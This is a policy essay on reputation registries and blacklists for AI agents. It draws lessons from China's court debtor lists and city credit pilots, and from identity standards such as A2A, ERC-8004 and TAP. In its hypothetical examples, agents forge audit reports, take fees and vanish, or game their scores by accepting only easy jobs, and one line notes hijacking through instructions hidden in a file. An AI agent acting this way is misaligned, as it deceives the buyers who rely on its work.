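# Reputation Systems and Blacklists for Governing AI Agents, with Evidence from China's Debtor Lists and City Credit Pilots

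## What reputation systems, blacklists and AI agents are

A reputation system gathers reports of how people, firms or programs have behaved and shows the reports to others who are deciding whether to deal with them. A blacklist names parties whom its users refuse to serve. Lenders, online marketplaces and governments have long kept such records. Since 2013, China's courts have published the names of debtors who evade judgments, and some Chinese cities have tried giving residents points for conduct. Several organizations now propose similar records for AI agents, which are programs that run on an AI model and take actions, such as buying or publishing, with little human supervision.

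Suppose a company tells its purchasing agent to have some software checked for security holes. An unfamiliar agent offers to do the work for a fee paid in advance. The offer includes a name, a description of the seller's skills and an address for sending the job. The buyer cannot tell from these details whether the seller will do a proper audit, keep the money and disappear, or send back a fluent report that misses the worst hole. The bad report may be the hardest to guard against, because a buyer who could spot its flaws might not have needed to pay for an audit.

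A human buyer would check which firm is behind an offer, ask others about it, and rely on the courts if the deal went wrong. *AgentCity* (2026), a proposal for governing economies of agents, argues that identity, reputation and legal enforcement all work poorly for agents that may be pseudonymous, temporary or active across several jurisdictions. If so, reputation alone would be a weak basis for governing them.

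### The agent, its operator and its model

*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, describes a travel assistant that shows how the parts of an agent fit together. When a person asks for an international trip, a language model interprets the request and composes instructions. Other software carries those instructions to tools that look up visa rules and flights, and brings back the results. The agent is the whole arrangement, including the model, its tools and its permissions. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and could have to answer for what it does.

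The distinction matters because a record of misconduct has to be attached to a particular model, agent or operator. Thousands of operators can run agents on the same model, and one operator can run thousands of agents. An operator can also replace the model overnight while keeping the agent's name, so the agent may keep a good record based on a model it no longer uses. Blame is also hard to assign, since a poor audit could result from a weak model or from an operator who told the agent to cut corners. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes another case, in which a trustworthy agent carries out a malicious person's instructions and its own reputation is damaged.

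Two open protocols connect such agents to the world: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, standardises how an agent uses tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in 2025, standardises how one agent finds another and hands it a task. Both fix how the parties communicate and leave whether to trust the other side to the application, as Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*

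This gap exists in widely used software. The MCP project's July release post, Model Context Protocol (2026), reports close to half a billion downloads a month for its main software kits. Two months earlier, the NSA had warned that the protocol did not define how to tie a session to an identity and that authorisation was optional. The July version tightened the authorisation rules, but *InterSAGE* (2026), an August proposal for secure links between agents, lists agent identity and mutual authentication among the things MCP's core specification does not define.

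A2A goes somewhat further by having each agent publish an "agent card", a file that describes what it can do and how to reach it. The operator can sign the card cryptographically. More than 150 organisations back the standard, and companies already use it in finance and supply chains, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026). Ghumare's developer guide, *A2A v1.0* (2026), explains that the buyer gets a card, a task number and progress reports but, by design, never sees the seller's model, memory or tools. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card. The buyer must still decide separately whether to delegate work to the organisation behind the key, according to the second part of Ghumare's *A2A v1.0* (2026).

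### Scores and lists

A registry could help the buyer. In this field, a registry is a shared record of which agents exist, who controls them and, in some designs, how they have behaved. It can present that behavior as a reputation score or an exclusion list.

A reputation score is a number computed from reports of past conduct. It is a matter of degree, and whoever consults it still decides what to do. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as an agent's public history and trust as a private threshold that each buyer sets for the job at hand. A buyer might trust the same seller to proofread a web page but not to audit a bank.

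An agent or operator is either on an exclusion list or off it, and being on it triggers a penalty, usually refusal of service. Whoever keeps the list in effect chooses one threshold for everybody, so an error can do more harm than it would in a score. A mistaken complaint might lower a seller's score from 94 to 92, and a buyer who knows the seller can ignore the drop. If the same complaint tips the seller onto a list, it can end the seller's business. A list therefore needs a standard of proof, whereas a score can make some use of doubtful evidence by giving it little weight.

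A single score can mislead by combining results from different kinds of work. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives an invented example in which two agents bid to audit a financial program that handles $10 million. The first has done 500 debugging jobs with a 92% success rate, confirmed by automated tests. The second has done 50 debugging jobs with an 88% success rate and 30 security audits with an 85% success rate, and human experts checked the audits by hand. The second agent's combined success rate is about 87%, so a single overall score favours the first agent on both volume and quality. But the second agent has much better evidence for this job. The example shows that averaging can mislead buyers even when every report is honest, though not how often this happens.

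A reputation score works like a blacklist when a system sets a minimum score. If the minimum is 60, an agent scoring 59 is excluded. *AgentCity* includes such a minimum for access to its "missions". Tomašev and colleagues propose automatic "circuit breakers" that would cancel an agent's permissions across a whole chain of delegated work if its score fell suddenly, so an agent could be excluded without any person deciding it. Anyone judging a registry should therefore check how other systems use its scores, whatever the scores are called.

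### Informing, deterring and excluding

Either form can do three jobs. It can inform buyers, deter misconduct, or exclude those who have misbehaved.

Informing is the least demanding, since the record only has to predict conduct better than a guess. A buyer with a useful record can also spend less on checking the work.

Deterrence requires that the party tempted to cheat should lose something by it. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model reputation as a kind of capital. A better score and a longer track record both bring in more business, and an agent that cheats takes a one-off gain, loses that capital and starts again from a worse position. In simplified form, cheating pays when

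$$G > (V - V_0) + K$$

where *G* is what the agent can take today, *V* is the value of its future business under its present name, *V*₀ is the value of its business after a fresh start, and *K* is the direct cost of starting again. Say *V* is $10,000 and *K* is $50. If a newcomer can rebuild quickly, so that *V*₀ is $8,000, any theft above $2,050 is worthwhile. If rebuilding is slow and *V*₀ is $1,000, the figure rises to $9,050. There is a catch, because a better reputation also brings in larger jobs, and larger jobs mean more to steal. Good standing raises both sides of the inequality.

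Exclusion can protect buyers even from an agent that is incompetent or whose operator does not care about the future, because it does not depend on incentives in this way. It does, however, need an identity that lasts. Gatta and colleagues note that a central platform can suspend an account, keep its history and demand verified payment details before letting anyone back in, while an open network on which anybody can create an identity has fewer such controls. Measures short of exclusion include capping the value of each transaction or requiring human oversight for agents with thin or poor records.

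### Fake identities and wrong judgements

Sybil identities and whitewashing are two kinds of manipulation that recur throughout this subject. Sybil identities are multiple identities that one party secretly controls, often to fake ratings. For example, an operator might register fifty agents and have forty-nine of them praise the fiftieth. Whitewashing means dropping an identity with a bad record and returning under a new one, as when an auditor with three complaints closes and reopens the next day under another name.

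Whitewashing, or escaping a bad reputation by taking a new name, also harms honest new agents. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) observed that when new names are free, people naturally distrust every newcomer, since any of them may be an old offender. They proved that in a large population of players who meet at random and occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement achieves much more cooperation than one in which newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment at first.

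The other two terms describe errors in the system's ratings. A false positive is an honest party that the system rates as bad, such as a careful auditor whose score drops because an automated checker raised a false alarm. A false negative is a bad party that the system rates as good, such as an agent that keeps a high score by accepting only easy jobs.

False positives on a blacklist can outnumber correct listings even when the test used to compile it looks accurate. If 100 of 10,000 agents are dishonest, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the honest agents will list 90 dishonest agents and 495 honest ones. About 85% of the listed agents are then honest, and with the same test that share rises as misconduct becomes rarer.

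### Why people want these systems, and what sceptics fear

One argument for reputation systems is that nobody will sue over a transaction as small as a $20 audit, especially across a border against an operator they cannot name. A shared record lets buyers learn from the experience of earlier ones and lets good sellers build a reputation. Without one, buyers would probably retreat to a few large platforms that vet and expel sellers themselves. That might work quite well, but it would give those companies a great deal of power and leave small operators dependent on them.

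Some people doubt that the records will mean anything, and some evidence supports them. Xiong and colleagues studied public registries that follow ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, on three blockchains, and flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers as showing coordinated Sybil behaviour.

Other sceptics worry about the opposite outcome, that a record will work well enough to follow people everywhere. Friedman and Resnick defended anonymity on the internet because support forums for people with AIDS could not function without it, and because whistle-blowers and political dissidents also rely on it. A registry that names every operator would expose both companies that sell audits through an agent, which have a weak claim to anonymity, and people who use an agent to ask about an illness, who have a strong one.

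*Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) compared five protocols, including MCP, A2A and ERC-8004, and found that none defines when to pass a decision to a human. The paper studies how groups of agents make collective decisions, so the finding bears only indirectly on blacklists. Still, an operator who wants to contest an agent's bad score will find no set procedure for doing so in those specifications.

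Binding each agent firmly to a named operator eases some of these fears but worsens others. It makes it harder to post fake reviews or start over under a new identity, but it also makes a wrongful listing harder to escape and removes the anonymity that some users need.

### The decisions in order

Anyone who builds such a system makes seven decisions, deliberately or by default. Suppose the auditing agent from the opening case took the fee and sent back a forged report.

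1. Whom to identify. The record could attach to the agent, to its operator or to the model underneath.
2. What conduct leads to a listing. One forged report, three complaints and a court's finding would produce very different lists.
3. How to score. Someone must choose whose reports count, how much each one weighs, and whether debugging and auditing share a number.
4. Which penalties follow. The seller might get a warning beside its name, a limit on the size of its jobs, or refusal by every marketplace that reads the registry. The penalty might also reach the operator's other agents, which had no part in the forgery.
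5. How to correct errors. If the report was in fact sound, the seller needs somebody with the power to say so, and everyone who copied the bad entry needs to hear of it.
6. How a listing ends. It could lapse with time, or end when the seller refunds the buyer. If it never ends, the operator has every reason to come back under a new name.
7. How to measure success. A long list shows only that the registry has been busy. The useful comparison is between what buyers lose to fraud with the system and what they would have lost without it.

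The order matters because early choices limit later ones. A registry that identifies only agents cannot penalise operators and will struggle to stop them from returning. Later choices can also force changes to earlier ones. If a designer chooses a severe penalty at the fourth step, every false positive does more harm, so the designer must return to the second step and require better proof.

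## What China built, and what Western media reported

China's record bears on all seven decisions, but "social credit system" refers to several schemes that different bodies run under different rules. Foreign accounts have often merged these schemes into one national score for every citizen, so a designer who relies on those accounts will draw lessons from a system that does not exist.

### Four schemes under one name

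The Berlin research institute MERICS, in *China's Social Credit System in 2021*, counted 47 institutions involved in the system, some with conflicting aims. Together, they had issued thousands of documents without clearly defining "credit". Readers most often confuse four schemes with one another.

| Scheme | Who runs it | Whom it covers | What counts | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Court blacklist | The Supreme People's Court and the courts below it | People and firms that evade a judgment | Refusing to obey a ruling despite having the means | Public naming, bars on flights and other costly spending, penalties from other agencies |
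| Regulators' lists of serious offenders | Ministries and local agencies, each in its own field | Mainly companies and the people who run them | Serious breaches of rules on matters such as food, tax or pollution | Public naming, closer inspection, penalties from other agencies |
| City point scores | City governments | In the later pilots, residents who sign up | Mostly official paperwork | Minor rewards |
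| Sesame Credit | Ant Financial, the payments firm linked to Alibaba | Customers who opt in | Shopping and financial history | Waived deposits and similar perks |

Most blacklist entries come from the courts. In 28 "model cities" that serve as test beds for the national system, MERICS found just over 700,000 people and companies on blacklists, about 0.5% of the cities' combined population. Between 70% and 90% of the entries were for people who refused to pay court judgments although they had the money. If that range holds for the 28 cities together, the courts made between 490,000 and 630,000 of the listings, and regulators made the rest.

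Regulators publish their lists on a national website, Credit China, as the legal scholar Jamie Horsley explained in the Foreign Policy article *China's Orwellian social credit score isn't real*. According to MERICS, 1.1% of companies nationwide were on blacklists in 2019. If a company is listed for "severe untrustworthiness", its legal representative and whoever was directly responsible can also face penalties.

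When one Chinese agency blacklists a person or firm, many others also impose penalties under agreements between the agencies. This practice is known as joint punishment. In *Untrustworthy* (Verfassungsblog, 2019), Jeremy Daum of Yale Law School gives the example of a firm that regulators blacklist for selling tainted food. The listing can count against the firm if it applies to run a securities business. This is a spillover punishment, a penalty that affects people or areas of life unconnected with the original misconduct.

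A few dozen towns and cities have given residents points. MERICS compares the later pilots to airline loyalty programmes, because people join by choice and can lose at most a small perk. Only about 5% of people in Xiamen activated an account, 1.5% in Wuhu and 15% in Hangzhou. Each city used its own scoring criteria, and the central government banned punishments for low scores.

Sesame Credit reached far more people. In the Washington Post article *China's plan to organize its society relies on 'big data'*, Denyer (2016) reported that tens of millions of users with high scores could rent cars and bicycles without a deposit. On the dating site Baihe, 15% of users displayed their scores to attract partners.

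Most people who had a score had volunteered for it and stood to lose little. Heavy penalties applied to people on blacklists, which didn't use scores. In the popular picture, everyone has a score, and the blacklists' penalties depend on it.

### How the single score took shape

The starting point was the *Planning Outline for the Construction of a Social Credit System (2014-2020)* (2014), which the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in response to a run of food scandals, counterfeits and commercial fraud. The State Council wanted records of how well people, firms, officials and courts met their obligations, and it wanted agencies to share them. The outline called for blacklists in every industry and credit records on all individuals nationwide, but it did not order a single score for each citizen.

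The original plan told officials to evaluate "the online behaviour of netizens" and record a credit rank for each. The Chinese word for this rank, *dengji*, means a grade or level. Officials were also to blacklist people for fraud and for online "rumourmongering". MERICS is right that the plan did not include an all-encompassing score, but the online ranks were close enough to one that a reader in 2014 had some reason to fear it.

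Chinese state media described a national system for assessing individuals, which encouraged the idea that China would score them. On 27 June 2014, China Daily (2014) told English readers about a system "to assess individuals and government agencies". A month later, *Credit Will Speak* (Yin, 2014), an article in Beijing Review, described one that would "record and assess honesty of individuals".

Translation probably contributed to Western media reports of a score. Horsley notes that English translations often use "credit scoring" for the Chinese term for credit reporting, although the central bank's standard credit reports contain no score. The government also gives every company a "universal social credit code", which sounds like a rating but is a registration number.

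People could also see Ant's Sesame Credit working on their phones. In 2015 the central bank authorised eight companies, including Sesame Credit, to seek licences as credit reporting agencies. Some of the eight already scored their customers. None qualified, and in 2018 the central bank licensed one new agency, Baihang, with the eight as shareholders. In the meantime, foreign reporters could describe a shopping company's score as a trial run for the state's. Ant's score did take account of what customers bought and how they behaved socially. According to Horsley, confusion between the two scores led to the belief that the state could punish people for buying the wrong things.

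Denyer's article, published in October 2016, shows how the pieces came together. It opens by asking readers to imagine a government that "awards you a single score that measures how 'trustworthy' you are", and warns that this could be China by 2020. Denyer wrote that the ambition was to gather all available information on companies and citizens and "assign each of them a score". The evidence came from three places:

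- A genuine national document, from September 2016, that listed penalties for people and firms that broke trust.
- A 2010 trial in Suining, a county in Jiangsu province, which gave residents points and sorted them into grades from A to D. Residents protested, and the county said it had dropped the grades.
- Sesame Credit and its seven competitors, which Denyer described as "government-approved pilot projects".

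None of these was a national score. The first had penalties but no points, the county had already backed away from its grades, and the companies had permission to apply for licences but never received them. Denyer did include cautions, noting for example that the government had not announced how any score would work. The Leiden scholar Rogier Creemers also told the paper that scoring 1.3 billion people would be a huge challenge.

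A year later, these cautions had disappeared from the coverage. In October 2017, Nonprofit Quarterly, commenting on a Wired UK article, described the 2014 document as the government's "plan for a national 'trust score' system". Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, collected headlines from the period, including one that China "has started ranking citizens with a creepy 'social credit' system". At the time, some cities were awarding points and the courts were listing debtors, but no agency was ranking the population.

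On 4 October 2018, the US vice president repeated the claim in a speech at the Hudson Institute in Washington. In *On the Administration's Policy toward China*, Pence (2018) described "an Orwellian system premised on controlling virtually every facet of human life", which he called the "Social Credit Score". He then quoted what he said was its official blueprint, under which the trustworthy would "roam everywhere under heaven" and people without credit would struggle to move even one step.

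Only half of that quotation matches the 2014 plan. In Creemers's translation, people who break trust "meet with difficulty at every step", and the Chinese idiom, *cunbu nanxing*, means that someone can hardly move an inch. The line about roaming under heaven is not in the plan, which promises the trustworthy only that they will benefit everywhere.

In January 2017 a deputy head of China's main planning agency quoted Xi Jinping using the same idiom, including its harsh half, at a 2016 meeting. Xi had called for a system in which people who broke trust in one place would face limits everywhere. Suzhou's social credit office printed the speech in its bulletin, *苏州市社会信用体系建设工作简报* (2017). Pence was wrong about the score and wrong to claim that the system governed nearly all of life, but he did not exaggerate how severely China's leaders wanted to treat the people they listed.

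### What the corrections rest on

Anyone preparing that speech could have consulted *China's 'Social Credit System' Isn't What It Sometimes Seems* (Creemers, 2018), published five months earlier. Creemers had worked through the primary documents and concluded that the system was "not, in fact, one system" but a collection of central and local projects, some public and some private.

Horsley replied directly to Pence later in 2018, drawing on national documents, local and industry rules, and the joint punishment agreements. These tied penalties to breaches of law or contract, and Horsley found no basis in them for punishing people over shopping habits or political loyalty. Horsley also disputed that the system collects data on every citizen, writing that adults were unlikely to appear in the database unless they ran a business, had a loan or credit card, had broken the law or had defaulted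 on a judgment. This correction is useful, but the exceptions include anyone with a credit card.

Daum also relied on legal texts, and found that neither the 2014 plan nor any other high-level legal document on social credit mentions a "social credit score". Local schemes deducted points for breaking the law, but the deduction mattered much less than the ordinary penalty. A drunk driver, for example, has more reason to worry about a criminal conviction than about lost points. According to Daum, most residents did not know about even the best-known schemes. In a later article, *Far From a Panopticon, Social Credit Focuses on Legal Violations*, he reached a similar view of two draft national directories, which set out what agencies may record and which penalties they may impose.

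Journalists revised the story in 2019. *The complicated truth about China's social credit system* (Kobie, 2019), published by Wired UK in June, called the reality "more complicated — and in some ways, worse" than the science fiction. In July, Lydia Emmanouilidou of the radio programme The World and Louise Matsakis of Wired judged much of the Western account "outright false" (Emmanouilidou and Matsakis, 2019). But two years later, New York University's Center for Human Rights and Global Justice (2021) found that the idea of a single score was still entrenched in Western discussion, and that people still mistook Sesame Credit and a similar score from Tencent for government programmes.

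MERICS supplied numbers that the legal readings lacked. Its researchers built a database of 1,456 national and provincial documents and about 1,000 more from cities, then gathered figures on who was on the lists and who had joined the city schemes. These figures are the strongest evidence that the single score never existed, because written rules show only what officials were supposed to do. But the figures depend on what Chinese authorities publish and share. MERICS found that for various industry blacklists, only 10% to 25% of the records reached the central databases, so a count that relied on those databases could miss most of the entries.

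### What the critics had right

People who criticized the imaginary score were often worried about real problems. The penalties were severe and the safeguards were weak. Horsley, who helped correct the myth, reported that the grounds for listing were sometimes unclear and that agencies sometimes failed to notify the people they listed. One university wrongly turned away an admitted student because the student's father had not repaid a bank loan. MERICS found that the same blacklist included companies with unpaid fines as small as 600 yuan and companies that had defaulted on loans of more than a billion.

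Some of the sharpest criticism came from inside China. In *社会信用体系建设的法治之道*, a law journal article on social credit and the rule of law, Peking University professor Shen Kui argued that the penalties often breached basic legal principles and that the whole project faced a crisis of legality as a result. The principles he named included proportionality, fairness and the ban on improper linkage. That ban stops officials from attaching a penalty to a matter unrelated to the offence, but joint punishment does so almost by design.

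The political cases were real as well. In 2020, parents in Inner Mongolia who withdrew their children from schools over a compulsory Mandarin curriculum faced threats of blacklisting, according to MERICS. In the model city of Anqing, officials blacklisted a resident for "causing panic" after the resident posted a video of an ambulance collecting someone with suspected Covid. MERICS points out that a system that enforces every regulation also enforces the censorship rules, so the usual defence, that social credit only enforces the law, is not very reassuring.

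The best-known case is that of the investigative journalist Liu Hu. CBS News reported in April 2018 that a court had ordered Liu to apologise for a series of social media posts and then ruled the apology insincere. Liu learned of the consequences when he could not book a flight because he was on the list of untrustworthy people.

A court ruled against Liu, a journalist, decided that he had not complied, and treated him as it would treat a debtor who was hiding money. Foreign commentators have used the case as proof that China scores its citizens' speech, but the mechanism was older and simpler than scoring, and no algorithm read his posts or lowered a score. Wang had warned in *Discredited*, an essay for the Committee to Protect Journalists, that a post the government deemed a "rumor" could lower a journalist's credit score and prevent her from getting a loan. Liu suffered the kind of harm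 Wang feared, and it may not have mattered much to him that it came through a court and a list instead of a score.

### Calling the system a myth

As the corrections spread, some writers began to understate the system. Metaviews' newsletter *Why the West Has More to Fear at Home Than in China* (April 2025) called it "mostly a myth" and described it as "a patchwork of bureaucratic databases and regulatory blacklists". The description is accurate, but it does not show that the system is mostly a myth. A patchwork of blacklists can keep someone off a plane or out of a profession, and hundreds of thousands of people and companies were on such lists in the 28 model cities alone.

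Metaviews also argued that private credit scores in the West do more damage, by shutting people out of housing, education and health care. Those scores may well affect more people, which would be a reason to worry about them, but the Chinese lists are still real.

The project was also continuing. Five weeks before the newsletter appeared, the central offices of the Communist Party and the State Council issued *关于健全社会信用体系的意见* (2025), a set of opinions on improving the system. They called for unified rules and for coverage of every type of entity, including government bodies. They also called for reasonable and lawful rewards and punishments, which suggests that complaints like Shen's had some effect. For companies, they took a "comprehensive public credit evaluation" as the foundation, so grading firms is official policy, although giving citizens a general score is not.

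The low share of people on the lists is only limited reassurance, because the lists can also affect people who are not on them. MERICS regards general deterrence as one of the system's main purposes, and state media publicise the punishments so that everyone else takes notice. In a China Youth Daily survey, 83.9% of respondents feared that they might be blacklisted without knowing it. The survey does not show that this fear changed anyone's behaviour, but it suggests that the lists worried many people who were never on them.

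Both errors come partly from the gap between plans and practice. *Trust is good, control is better*, a Leiden University dissertation, describes a Party vision of governing through data that often clashed with what officials managed to implement. People who read only the plans overestimated the system. Later readers looked for the system the plans described, did not find it, and in some cases concluded that nothing had been built.

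### Wrong lessons for an agent registry

China's blacklists did a great deal of harm because many agencies acted on every entry, while the later city scores did little because nothing important depended on them. A designer who believes the myth that China ran a single score will probably see numbers as the dangerous part and choose a plain exclusion list because it seems more modest. A designer who admires the mythical score could make the opposite mistake and copy it, believing China has shown that a general score can govern conduct at scale, which China never tested.

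Technology also mattered less than the myth suggests. MERICS found that officials in model cities shared information through Excel worksheets and WeChat, and that people made the important decisions. The lists were powerful because other agencies had agreed to act on them. An agent registry kept in a short text file could be just as powerful if every large marketplace refused to deal with the agents listed in it.

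A designer who mistakes an identity code for a score could reject permanent identifiers for operators, which don't rate anyone and may be needed to stop whitewashing. If they think Sesame Credit is a state programme, they may also reject a voluntary marketplace score that only reduces the deposit a reliable agent must post. That seems to be one of the safer uses of a score, provided nobody else makes it a condition of entry.

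Fragmentation often made matters worse for the people on China's lists. MERICS found a foreign company whose serious offence appeared on one official platform but not on another. Horsley described a man whose bank refused him a credit card because nobody had told it that he was off the blacklist. Similarly, if several marketplaces copy one another's exclusion lists, an operator that clears its name with the first may still have to find and persuade all the others. Designers who accept the "myth" account will learn nothing from China, and may even regard fragmentation as a safeguard because no single body controls everything.

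Liu Hu's case shows a risk in even the most careful design, which would list an operator only after a court or arbitrator had ruled against it. That rule would prevent listings based on malicious complaints or faulty automated checks, and it is much better than listing on suspicion. But the registry would also list operators because of unjust rulings by any court it recognised. An operator whose agent published accurate reports of corruption could lose a defamation case in one country and then be refused business by marketplaces everywhere.

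## Tying an AI agent's identity to someone who answers for it

When a Chinese court blacklists a debtor, it can assume that the debtor's identity will stay the same. Every citizen has an 18-digit identity number for life and must give it to buy a train ticket or open a bank account. Firms have an equivalent, the unified social credit code. Rules that China's market regulator issued in December 2025 define the code as unique nationwide and unchanged for the organisation's whole life. A blacklist entry stays with a firm even if it changes its name, address and line of business.

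An owner can still close a blacklisted firm and register another, but penalties on legal representatives help by tying the record to a person, who cannot get a second ID number.

An AI agent starts with no fixed identity. Its name is a line in a file, and its operator can copy the agent in seconds, sell it, or run ten thousand copies at once. The builders of an agent registry must therefore decide what counts as the same agent over time, and link that agent to a person or organisation that can pay a refund or appear in court.

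### What counts as the same agent

Suppose the security auditor from the opening case earns a good record over two years of honest work, and then its model, tools, instructions or operator changes. A buyer who wants to know how good the next audit will be cares about the first three, but one who wants somebody to sue cares about the operator, which can change separately.

| Change | Does the old record still predict the work? | Does the same party answer for it? |
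|---|---|---|
| The operator renames the agent | Yes | Yes |
| The operator starts 1,000 copies | Mostly, while the copies keep the same tools and instructions | Yes |
| The operator replaces the model | Perhaps not | Yes |
| The operator sells the agent | Only until the new owner changes something | No |
| A stranger copies the agent's code | Partly | No |

Renaming is the easy case, and any permanent number deals with it.

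Copies of an agent are harder to handle, because intuitions about people mislead. A forged report by one brother is weak evidence against the other, but if one of 1,000 identical agents forges a report, the other 999 would quite possibly do the same when given the same job. A complaint about one copy should therefore count against them all until the copies diverge. One may build up its own memory of past jobs, or an attacker may hijack it with instructions hidden in a file it reads. A registry that keeps a separate record for each copy loses useful evidence, but a single shared record can punish 999 sound agents for one hijacking.

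When an agent switches to a new model, it probably makes sense to keep the agent's number but label each report with the model version that did the work. Buyers could then treat a new version as promising but unproven. But an operator who switches to a cheaper model has good reason not to mention it, and buyers using A2A cannot see the change. A registry could ask the company hosting the model to sign a statement of which version ran, though that would add another party to the scheme.

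An agent may be sold for innocent reasons, such as one company buying another. China's firm codes also allow a clean record to pass to new owners, because a company keeps its code when its shares change hands. A registry can at least show the date of the sale and separate the present owner's record from the previous owner's.

No single rule determines whether an agent is still "the same". A registry with only one number per agent has to favour either prediction or accountability. A registry can avoid that choice by storing an operator number, an agent number and a version label, and attaching each report to all three.

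### Proving who sent the agent

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the most fine-grained proposal, an ID for each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it, which might include safety certifications or whom to contact if the system malfunctions. The researchers compare this to aircraft, where each Boeing 747 has its own identity but inspectors can also learn from faults in other 747s. In the version they explored, the company that deploys the system would issue the ID, so what the ID proves depends on how well that company knows its customers.

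This would help an investigator trace a single harmful session. It is less suited to reputation, because a ten-minute session is too short to build one, so the record would have to be attached to something that lasts longer. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Chan and another group of colleagues treated binding an agent to a legal identity as a separate task from certifying how it behaves. This separation is useful because an agent can be well identified and still be a bad auditor.

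South, Marro and colleagues (2025) took up the link between an agent and its user in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. Their design extends OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind "sign in with" buttons on websites, and uses three digital tokens:

- A user token, from a provider such as an employer or email company, shows who the user is.
- An agent token describes the agent.
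- A delegation token links the two and states what the agent may do.

A shop that receives an order can then check that the user authorised this agent to spend, say, up to $200. The user can withdraw the permission later. But the shop can't learn more about the user than the account provider knows, and an email company may know only a password.

Websites already face a simpler form of the problem, because any program can pretend to be an ordinary browser. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a working group on Web Bot Auth, a method for bots to sign their requests. The operator publishes a public key on its own web domain, and the agent signs each request with the matching private key. The website fetches the public key and uses it to check the signature. A valid signature proves that the request came from somebody who controls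 that domain, but it doesn't identify them, and a new domain costs only a few dollars. If the agent misbehaves, the website can refuse its requests, but only the operator can withdraw the key.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began with agents inside organisations. In February 2026, its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, on how companies could apply existing standards such as OAuth to their agents. A company knows who deployed each agent on its own network and can cut off its access. The buyer in the opening case lacks both that knowledge and that control.

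### The ERC-8004 Identity Registry

ERC-8004 starts from the stranger's problem. De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, published the first draft in August 2025 as an extension of A2A, which they thought assumed that the two sides already trusted each other. They proposed three registries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly:

- The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and tells others where to find it.
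- The Reputation Registry gives clients a standard way to leave feedback.
- The Validation Registry records the verdicts of independent checkers, who might run a job again or examine a cryptographic proof that an agent did it correctly.

The standard leaves payments to other systems. Buyers are supposed to demand more checking as the stakes rise, from ordering a pizza to getting a medical diagnosis.

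In Ethereum's first draft, an agent had a number, a web domain and a blockchain address, and users had to check that the domain belonged to the agent. The later text made each registration an NFT, the type of token used for digital collectibles. To register, an operator sends a request from any blockchain address. The registry assigns the next number, records that address as the owner, and stores a pointer to a registration file that the operator writes. The file gives the agent's name, a description, a picture and the addresses where other software can reach it.

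Nobody ever asks who the owner is. According to the standard's security notes, cryptography cannot guarantee that the advertised skills work or are harmless. QuickNode's *ERC-8004 Identity Registry* (2026), a developer guide to the newer interface, describes one real check, on the wallet that the agent uses for its operations. A verified wallet helps a buyer avoid paying an impostor, but it doesn't reveal the owner's name. Free and anonymous registration also makes Sybil identities cheap to create, as the coordinated reviewers that Xiong and colleagues found suggest.

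The standard describes no way to revoke an identity, which fits its aim of a "censorship-resistant" identifier. Concordium's *CIS-8004* (2026), a version of the Identity Registry for another blockchain, adds a function for revoking agents.

Because the registration is a token, its owner can sell it, and the feedback goes with it. *Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)*, a proposal for a rival design, gives the example of an agent that builds up a high score over two years and then passes to a buyer who did nothing to earn it. The ledger does show the token moving to a new address. But under Ethereum's draft ERC-8217, an owner could bind an agent to another token, such as a collectible character, and whoever held that token would control the agent. Selling the second token would not change the agent's own ownership record, so anyone checking whether the agent had been sold would need to know about that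 token and watch it too.

One agent can also have several identities without intent to deceive. Each blockchain has its own registry, and *TAP*'s developer has an agent registered on three chains. The agent has a separate number and score on each, and none of the chains holds proof that the three registrations belong together. The operator can list the other registrations in the agent's file, but nobody verifies the list. The post counts about 200,000 registered agents on more than 23 chains, so the number of distinct agents must be lower, perhaps much lower.

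*TAP* would give such an agent one main identity that its owner cannot transfer. The owner proves control of each registration by signing a message, and an authorised reporter copies the feedback from that registration's chain to the main identity. Penalties stay on the main identity even if the owner later unlinks the chain where the agent earned them. This is a clear improvement on ERC-8004, but the owner chooses which registrations to link. An owner with two good records and one terrible one can link only the good ones. The owner can also sell the private key that controls the account, although a careful buyer would worry that the seller had kept a copy.

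The numbering is a smaller problem. *TAP* takes the account's address, divides it by ten million and uses the remainder as the agent's number, so only *N* = 10,000,000 numbers exist. If addresses behave like random draws, the chance that at least two of *n* agents share a number is roughly

$$1 - e^{-n^2/2N}$$

The chance that at least two agents share a number reaches one half at about 3,700 agents. With 200,000 agents, around 2,000 pairs would share a number. The contract would have to reject the later agent in each pair or risk giving it another agent's record. Longer numbers would solve the problem.

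### Tying an identity to a chip

*Agent Identity Managenment* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is an Internet-Draft, a proposal of a kind that anyone can submit to the IETF. Posting a draft does not mean that the IETF endorses it, and drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them. This one was posted in November 2025 and had expired by the following May.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026), a more developed draft now in its fifth revision, would make identities scarce by tying each one to a physical chip. Many computers contain a security chip holding a key that the manufacturer has certified. A registrar verifies that the chip holds the key, and a central registry checks that the chip does not already back another identity. If both checks succeed, the registry creates a permanent number that it will never reassign. An operator who wanted fifty Sybil identities would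 need fifty chips.

This holds only for the two strongest of Drake's five tiers, which use the chip in a computer or a separate security token. Agents on virtual machines go in a lower tier, because whoever runs the infrastructure can often create more keys at will. Many agents run on rented cloud servers, so much of the market may be unable to get the strongest guarantee. The lowest tier accepts software that isn't backed by hardware, clearly labelled as such.

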